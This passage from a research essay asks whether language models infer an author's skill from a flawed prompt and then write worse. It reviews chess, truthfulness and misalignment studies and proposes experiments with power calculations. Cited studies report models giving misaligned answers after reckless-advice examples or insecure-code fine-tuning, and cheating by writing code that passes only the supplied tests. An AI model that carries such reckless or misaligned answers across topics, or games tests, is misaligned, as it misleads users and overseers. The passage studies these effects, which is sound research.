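The researchers next tested whether these representations could support better moves. They retrained only the network's last layer, which turns activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the parameters, to choose the best move. They did this separately for each of the 71 facts, out of 172, that had enough suitable positions. In the lowest rating group, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

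Retraining can add ability as well as reveal it, so the researchers also trained a version of the last layer only on activations from the highest rating. When they applied this layer unchanged to activations from the lowest ratings, it still chose the best move 80.0% of the time. The information needed for a good move must therefore have been present in the model's activations for weak players, in nearly the same form as in its activations for strong players.

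These percentages apply to a favourable selection of positions, all of which Maia-2 could solve at its highest rating. The 172 facts are also all visible on the current board. Weak players often lose because they don't look several moves ahead, and Maia-2 might represent future moves less well at a low rating. Jiao and colleagues say their measurements don't cover this.

The repairs were also specific, since a last layer retrained on one fact did worse than the original on positions involving other facts, except at the lowest ratings. So the researchers made 71 separate repairs and did not find one general switch in the output layer. The rating given to Maia-2 is already a switch, so they didn't need to find one elsewhere. They also point out that the rating acts on attention throughout the network, so the damage may not happen in the last layer even though retraining that layer can undo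 it.

This study's main value for author inference is in showing that a network can produce a novice's mistake while representing what it would need to avoid it, which makes one part of the account plausible. This would explain how GPT-J could favour a right answer in its middle layers and then give a wrong one, and how coding agents could identify flaws they had just written. But copying heads that override a better answer would also explain those observations, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models use the same mechanism as the network in their study.

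### True answers on unrelated topics

Chess skill covers a single activity, but author inference also predicts that evidence about one subject should affect work on another. The most relevant research on this prediction concerns truthfulness. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) observe that no single source in the training data is right about everything. A medical agency may be reliable on vaccines and a newspaper on elections. The researchers propose that a model groups reliable sources together because their writing shares features, such as a formal style. The model can then infer which group a text belongs to and continue accordingly. They call a group of reliable sources a truthful persona.

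Their first experiment used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer falsely. They trained a probe on Alpaca's activations from before it began answering to predict whether its answer would be true. The best probe had an F1 score of about 65%, averaged over true and untrue answers in proportion to how common each was. If about 39% of the answers were true, as in a later test of the same model, always predicting "untrue" would score about 46%. The predictions were no better than chance when the model had processed only the standard instruction at the start, and they improved as it processed more of the question.

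Something in the wording of a question therefore influences whether Alpaca answers truthfully, and Alpaca's activations reflect it. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it may be the question's style or a false assumption in it. A question based on a myth is more likely to come from a page where people believe the myth. But the probe could also get a similar score by detecting how hard each question is, as could the feature that predicted failure on Python problems. Topic doesn't fully explain the result, since the probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories.

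In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated true rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. The questions are unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help the model answer a question about climate. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary questions from two other collections brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

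The rise was smaller when the researchers rated the answers themselves, from 31.7% to 58.0%. They also acknowledge that a model can exploit patterns in TruthfulQA. Many of its questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right reply. A model might learn from the examples to contradict the question, a rule about the form of an answer that has little to do with how reliable the speaker is.

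A second set of questions about common misconceptions provides a check on this. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of true answers in this set from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, which is too large a drop to be chance. So there is better evidence that bad answers spread beyond the original test, which is the effect that matters for studying weak prompts, than that good ones do.

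These results come from fine-tuning, like the research on emergent misalignment, but Joshi and colleagues also tried putting true answers in the prompt. Ten examples did not help much, while 20 substantially increased the share of true answers to other questions. The same doubt applies here, because a model that sees 20 answers contradicting their questions could learn to contradict the next question.

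### When truthfulness is shared and when it isn't

Researchers cannot control which sources of internet text tend to be right about which subjects, so Joshi and colleagues built an artificial language of arithmetic in which they could. Each line names an agent, an imaginary author, and then gives an equation. The equations use invented operators, each with a true meaning and a false one. For instance, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 make 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they make 1. The agents differ in how often they use the true meaning of each operator.

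In one version, truthfulness was a general trait. Some agents used each operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, while others did so at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about some operators and not others, and which ones varied by agent. The researchers trained a small four-layer network on each version.

The main test used four agents whose training equations covered only three of the four operators, and the network had to complete their equations for the fourth. When truthfulness was a general trait, the network carried each agent's truthfulness or untruthfulness on the first three operators over to the fourth. When it was not a general trait, this pattern disappeared, and the network even gave mostly false answers for the agent who had been truthful about all three operators, apparently because the most similar agent in the training data was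 wrong about the fourth.

An ideal reasoner would behave similarly. Suppose that half the agents use the true meaning 90% of the time and the other half 10%, for all operators. After one correct equation from an unknown agent, there is a 90% probability that the agent belongs to the truthful half. The probability that it answers correctly with an operator it hasn't used before is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If being right about one operator is unrelated to being right about another, this probability stays at 50%.

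This is good evidence that a network carries quality over from one kind of work to another only when the two are correlated in its training data, as author inference predicts. However, the prompt's only clue to whether an agent is truthful is a token at the start of each line that identifies the agent, and the network learns what each agent is like during training. The experiment therefore doesn't show a network inferring an author's character from a sample of work. Joshi and colleagues concede that a real language model would have to infer the agent from the text. Their network has more to infer than Maia-2, which receives the rating, but less than Karvonen's models, which have only the moves.

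They also acknowledge that they don't know which features real models use to distinguish truthful from untruthful sources. Their experiments indicate that such features exist, but they may be superficial. If a model has grouped reliable sources by their formal style, it could treat a false statement written in that style as true. A supporter of surface continuation could therefore accept nearly all of the findings and say that the model has learned which styles accompany which answers.

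The arithmetic network did share one property with Maia-2. Just before it wrote an answer, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its activations with 79% to 100% accuracy, whether the agent was truthful or untruthful. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent.

### How far this carries over to general language models

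A skill estimate is unusually useful for predicting chess moves. Given the position, much of the remaining uncertainty about the next move depends on how good the player is. In ordinary text, the next word also depends on the subject, genre, audience and much else, so estimating the writer's competence may improve predictions only a little. Karvonen's results show that a network with only 50 million parameters can learn to estimate skill through next-character prediction. General models are far larger and should have the capacity to do the same, but they may be less likely to learn it. Karvonen cautions that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language.

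A model's estimate of skill is also limited to the range of authors in its training data, and developers often remove weak ones. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4's training data included chess games only from players rated 1800 or higher. Such a model would have few examples of poor play, so after a series of blunders it might be as likely to predict a strong player's recovery as further blunders. If developers filter code and prose in the same way, newer models may match the quality of a prompt less closely simply because their training data contains less bad work.

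The kind of error also matters. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, wrong answers are as definite and as easy to compute as right ones. They define untruthful text as plausible misinformation that people repeat, and they exclude blatant errors. Such an untruthful agent resembles someone with mistaken beliefs more than a careless worker, whose mistakes vary from one occasion to the next.

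A model that imitates weak authors can outperform them if their mistakes vary. Mészáros and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model trained on chess games outplayed every player in its training data, because individual errors tend to cancel out when a model learns from many players. The careless programmer in the two-programmer example gets 40% of functions wrong, so a correct function is still most likely even if the model assigns all its probability to this programmer. A model that always picks the most probable token might then write good code even when it imitates a bad author. It would write bad code mainly where weak authors make the same mistake, as weak players presumably do in many of the positions where Maia-2 blunders. A model that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability would reproduce more of the author's carelessness, so the sampling method could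 affect how much of the loss in quality researchers see.

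## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A small network trained on chess or arithmetic can learn to estimate an author's skill. It is unclear whether general language models do the same when given a weak prompt, and whether that estimate makes their writing worse. Five kinds of experiment could help answer these questions.

### Why base models are better subjects

These experiments should give clearer results with base models than with assistants. An assistant's training may hide the effect or make it treat a remark about the text as a request. The chat format also marks the bad file as the user's writing, so the assistant's reply need not match its quality. A base model receives the file as one continuous text and only predicts what comes next.

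Some evidence suggests that base models follow their context more closely than instruction-tuned models do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models take over one speaker's part in human dialogues. They compared each new line with the other speaker's last one on features such as length, vocabulary and the use of pronouns and articles. Base models generally matched the other speaker's style more closely than the instruction-tuned versions did, and often more closely than the human whose lines they replaced. These features measure style, so the result doesn't establish that base models also match quality more closely.

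The base model still has to be able to write correct code after a clean prompt. Developers seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so researchers would probably have to use smaller open-weight ones.

### Does a bad loop lead to a missing check?

The first experiment tests whether one kind of flaw in the prompt leads to another kind in the output. Suppose a Python file contains two finished functions, one that adds up a list and one that counts its even numbers. In the flawed version, both loops stop one item early. The model then has to write a function that divides one number by another, with a docstring that says to return None if the second number is zero. This function needs no loop, so the old bug can't reappear. The researchers count how often the model leaves out the check for zero.

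The first two functions shouldn't need any checks themselves. If they needed checks and lacked them, the model could simply copy the omission.

Author inference predicts that the model will leave out more checks after the bad loops. Surface continuation predicts no change if it covers only patterns that the old and new functions share. Researchers should first count how many public files with bad loops also lack checks, so they know how large an increase to expect.

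The main confound is that flawed prompts might worsen the output for a reason unrelated to the writer. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to up to 16 tokens in questions that the models could otherwise answer. Accuracy fell, though less in larger models. Typos can lower accuracy just by making the question harder to read. The flaws should therefore appear only in the finished functions, and the description of the new function should be identical in every condition.

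A good control would keep the faulty loops and change their docstrings. If a docstring asks for the sum of all numbers except the last, a loop that stops one item early is correct. The code is then the same in both conditions, but it is evidence of a careless programmer only with the original docstrings. The new docstrings are about as unusual as the bugs, which also helps to control for the effect of unusual text.

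A test of bad loops could also include a placebo control, with correct but irrelevant code of the same length, to measure how any extra code affects the output. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which studies how context from a software project affects the security of generated code, includes a similar condition with security code from a different project.

The researchers should also score each kind of flaw separately, because one aspect of quality can improve while another gets worse, and a single overall score might then show no change. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) found that giving a model a persona led to fewer correct solutions but fewer "code smells", which are signs of poor coding practice such as badly formatted names.

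The closest existing result for code counts against author inference. Sun and colleagues found that flaws in neighbouring code made little consistent difference when flaws of the same kind could not arise in the new task. But they tested assistants working as agents, the models least likely to show the effect.

In at least one assistant, the effect of bad advice in a prompt has spread further, to answers on unrelated subjects. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless financial advice, presented as answers to continue. They then asked 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. The model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, and 31.4% of the time when the examples were about extreme sports. But the trait that spread was recklessness, which a very competent writer can also have.

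### Does an excuse help?

The second experiment keeps the flaws and changes who is to blame for them. A scanner could easily lose the equals sign from `<=`, which would make some loops stop one step early. Researchers could show the model two such loops followed by one of these notes:

- "The mistakes above are the scanner's, not the author's."
- "The mistakes above are the author's, not the scanner's."

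The notes contain the same words and the same warning, so neither the vocabulary nor the mention of mistakes can explain a difference in their effects. Another version could replace the scanner with a teacher who inserted the bugs on purpose for an exercise.

Both notes should add that the next function comes from the author's undamaged original. Otherwise, a good predictor would reproduce the scanner's damage in the next function too, and blaming the scanner for the earlier errors would not improve the output even if the model had inferred that the author was skilled.

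Author inference predicts that the model will write better code when a note attributes the faulty loops in the prompt to the scanner. Copying predicts no difference, because the loops themselves are unchanged. A null result would be hard to interpret, since the model might ignore the note. To check this, researchers could end the prompt with "The author of this file was" and measure whether the note changes the probability that the next word is "careless".

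In a similar test, Liu and colleagues kept the eight harmful answers but presented them as third-party documents, negative examples or other people's cases instead of as answers to continue. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. Author inference can explain this, since somebody else's bad advice is no evidence about the present writer. But explicitly telling the model to continue the documents' style raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%, while the same instruction had no effect with harmless advice. They acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce this pattern. Their reframing also changes the model's task from imitating answers to consulting documents, whereas the two notes about the scanner leave the task unchanged.

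GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the framings. If the examples don't affect a model, there is no effect for an excuse to remove, which is another reason to prefer base models.

Training prompts can also supply something like an excuse for bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour, but rewrote the training prompts to ask for it, for instance by requesting code that works only on the supplied tests. This stopped the models from learning the behaviour as a general habit. Author inference predicts this too, because a programmer who cheats on request may not cheat otherwise.

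However, the requests that drew out more of the behaviour before training also gave better protection. A simpler explanation is that a strong request already makes the model behave badly, so training has little left to change. The protection is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained models still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts that didn't affect the original model this way. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applies the idea earlier in training, reduced misaligned answers outside the training subject from 41% to 17% in one comparison.

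### Combining the two tests

The first two experiments are more informative together. Suppose the model gets 12% of loops wrong and leaves out 12% of checks after reading correct code. It then reads two faulty loops with one of the two notes, and has to write a function that needs either a loop or a check. All the error rates below are invented. "Inference" means that only the model's estimate of the author affects its error rates, "copying" means that only surface continuation does, and "both" means that the two effects add up.

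| | Note blames the author | Note blames the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| **New loop is faulty** | Inference 17%, copying 25%, both 30% | Inference 12%, copying 25%, both 25% |
| **New function lacks a check** | Inference 17%, copying 12%, both 17% | Inference 12%, copying 12%, both 12% |

In this example, copying adds 13 percentage points to the rate of faulty loops and nothing to the rate of missing checks. A low estimate of the author's skill adds five points to each rate, and the excuse removes those five points.

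The bottom row is the better test of author inference. A high rate of faulty loops is ambiguous, because a model that infers the author could also infer a programmer who keeps repeating one mistake. A rise in missing checks that disappears when the errors are attributed to the scanner would be hard to explain unless the model had estimated how good the original work was.

If the excuse reduced faulty loops but missing checks stayed at 12% in every condition, the model would seem to attribute a specific habit to the author, not a general lack of skill. If missing checks rose to 17% under both notes, the model might not be using the notes, or it might have learned to associate bad loops directly with missing checks.

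### How many completions are needed

A rise from 12% to 17% is less than a third of the rise to 28% that one flaw caused in the two-programmer example. Real skills are only partly correlated, so a small effect like this is worth planning for. The usual formula for the number of completions in each of two conditions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that an experiment would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a true rise of this size four times out of five. The calculation is:

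n = 7.85 × (0.1056 + 0.1411) / 0.0025 ≈ 775

The experiment needs about 775 completions per condition. Detecting a rise from 12% to 28% would take only about 95. The Codex experiment used 158 problems. With that many completions per condition, researchers could reliably detect a rise from 12% only if it reached about 24%.

The formula assumes that completions are independent, but completions of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. This increases the required number of completions by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of completions per prompt and r is the correlation among them. With ten completions per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the experiment would need about 2,170 completions per condition, from 217 prompts.

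Liu and colleagues guarded against this problem by averaging repeated answers to the same question, drawing ten separate sets of examples, and grouping similar questions so that near-duplicates didn't count as independent evidence.

### Telling the author from the page

Document-type inference would pass both tests so far. It predicts missing checks after bad loops if the same kind of page tends to have both. It also predicts that the excuse should help, because a loop damaged by the scanner suggests neither a homework forum nor a careless programmer.

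Changing the author within one page can separate author inference from document-type inference. For example, a forum thread could contain two functions by Anna, whose loops stop early, and two by Ben, whose loops are correct. The next post opens with one of their names and a request for a division function, and the model writes the code. Only the name differs between the two versions of the prompt. Document-type inference predicts the same quality in both, while author inference predicts more missing checks under Anna's name.

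Both people should be answering questions, since a model that recognises a question-and-answer site may expect better work from whoever gives the answers.

Copying could still produce a difference. When the model reaches the name "Anna", an induction head may attend to what followed that name earlier, which was bad code. The researchers should therefore score missing checks, because neither person's earlier functions needed checks.

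The experiment should also alternate who posted last, so that Anna's and Ben's code are equally far from the new post on average. A change of speaker can itself cause errors. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) found that open-source speech models made disproportionately more mistakes when the second turn of a dialogue came from a new speaker. Threads between two equally competent programmers would show how much a change of name alone lowers quality.

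The opposite test keeps the author the same and changes the type of document. The same weak functions by the same named programmer could appear under the heading of a homework forum or a published library. Document-type inference predicts better code under the library heading, while author inference predicts little difference once the model has seen enough of the programmer's work. A supporter of document-type inference might explain a lack of difference by counting each person's posts as a separate document, but that explanation would be the same as author inference.

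*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compared how often 14 open models reached the right final answer after an error in the user's message and after the same error in their own reply. For example, the wrong answer to 1 + 1 appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. On average, the models lost 64.5% of their accuracy when the error was in their own reply. With a loss of that size, a model that was right 80% of the time after a user's error would be right about 28% of the time after its own.

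This resembles a change of author, because the user's error isn't evidence about the assistant's competence. But when the error comes from the user, the model also starts a new turn, so both the speaker and the position in the conversation change. Tsui notes that the experiment can't separate these two changes and makes claims only about conversational role. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's own error reduced the gap by 89.3%, although the writer stayed the same. Tsui attributes much of the gap to training data in which replies rarely correct themselves, and a model could learn this pattern without estimating competence. In the forum test, both conditions start a new post, so starting a new turn can't explain a difference between them.

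### Switching off copying and steering skill

In the fourth experiment, researchers would find copying heads by testing which attention heads reproduce random tokens. They would also build a skill vector from the difference in the model's activations between code by strong and weak programmers, using code that doesn't contain the flaws under test. They would then switch off the heads, add the vector, or do both while the model continues the flawed file.

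If both explanations are partly right, the two interventions should remove different parts of the loss. These figures are invented too, and start from the "both" rates for the note that blames the author:

| Intervention | Faulty loops | Missing checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 17% |
| Copying heads off | 17% | 17% |
| Skill vector added | 25% | 12% |
| Both | 12% | 12% |

If copying is the whole explanation, switching off the heads should return the rate of faulty loops to 12%, and the skill vector should have no particular effect. If author inference is the whole explanation, the vector should remove all of the loss in quality. Switching off the heads might also reduce missing checks, if the model's estimate of the author depends on those heads.

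The main risk is that the vector improves code after any prompt, so researchers also have to steer the model after clean prompts and test whether the vector helps more after flawed ones. If the vector lowers the error rate from 17% to 12% after flawed prompts and leaves it at 12% after clean ones, detecting that difference takes about 1,440 completions in each of four conditions (flawed or clean prompts, with or without the vector). Testing random vectors of the same size and random sets of heads would show how much change comes from disturbing the network.

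*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives an equation in which a given strength of steering cancels a given number of examples, which suggests a stricter test. Researchers could find the strength that cancels the effect of two bad loops on the number of missing checks, then try that strength on other kinds of flaw. Roughly the same strength should work for every kind if one variable for skill governs them all, whereas each kind should need its own strength, or even its own vector, if it has its own mechanism.

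Researchers should decide how to build the vector before they see the results, because the same study found that vectors built from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors of the same size built from a single question.

Researchers have so far intervened on copying and skill separately. Halawi and colleagues removed copying heads, Karvonen steered chess skill, and Fuentes and Mueller steered with a vector built from statements about experience. Tsui's work is the closest precedent for separating two routes. Steering along a direction for conversational role led models to correct their own errors, and so did adding "Wait", but the two interventions worked through nearly independent pathways. A similar result for copying and skill would be strong evidence that each contributes to the drop in writing quality.

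### Training on authors whose skills do or don't go together

The last experiment controls the training data. Researchers would generate two large collections of documents by imaginary authors who add numbers, sort lists and spell words. In one collection, an author who is bad at one task is bad at all of them, while in the other, an author's skill at one task is unrelated to skill at the rest. Both collections should have the same overall error rates, number of authors and document lengths. No document should name its author, and the errors should be random so that there is no fixed rule to copy.

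The researchers would train a small network on each collection, then give each network a page of wrong sums and ask it to sort a list. Author inference predicts that the wrong sums will make the first network sort worse but not the second. Simple copying predicts no difference between the two networks.

But a network could pass this test by learning that wrong sums tend to come before badly sorted lists, without representing an author. To rule this out, experimenters should keep some pairs of tasks from appearing in the same training document. For example, some documents could combine sums with sorting and others could combine sorting with spelling, but none would combine sums with spelling. If wrong sums still lead to more spelling mistakes, the network must have connected them through something more general than a direct association. If the error rates are the same as in the two-programmer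 example, one wrong sum should raise the rate of spelling mistakes from 12% to 28%.

The same method can test document-type inference. Researchers could build one collection in which strong and weak authors both write for carefully edited and unedited pages, so that the author and the page each affect the error rate, and another in which strong authors write only for edited pages. In the second collection, separate estimates of author and page would add little, so a network might use one estimate of overall quality for both. Real training data may be closer to the second collection, in which case the forum test would show only a weak effect even in a model that does estimate quality.

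Joshi and colleagues have already run part of this experiment with their arithmetic agents, whose truthfulness was a general trait in one version but not the other. They trained networks on 8 to 20 operators, and probes for truthful answers worked better on new operators in the first version. But their agents were named and followed fixed rules, and Andreas's authors, though unnamed, differed in belief rather than skill. An experiment with unnamed authors who make random mistakes would come much closer to a weak prompt.

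A positive result would show that next-token prediction can produce a general estimate of competence from samples of work alone, but not that large language models have learned to make such an estimate.
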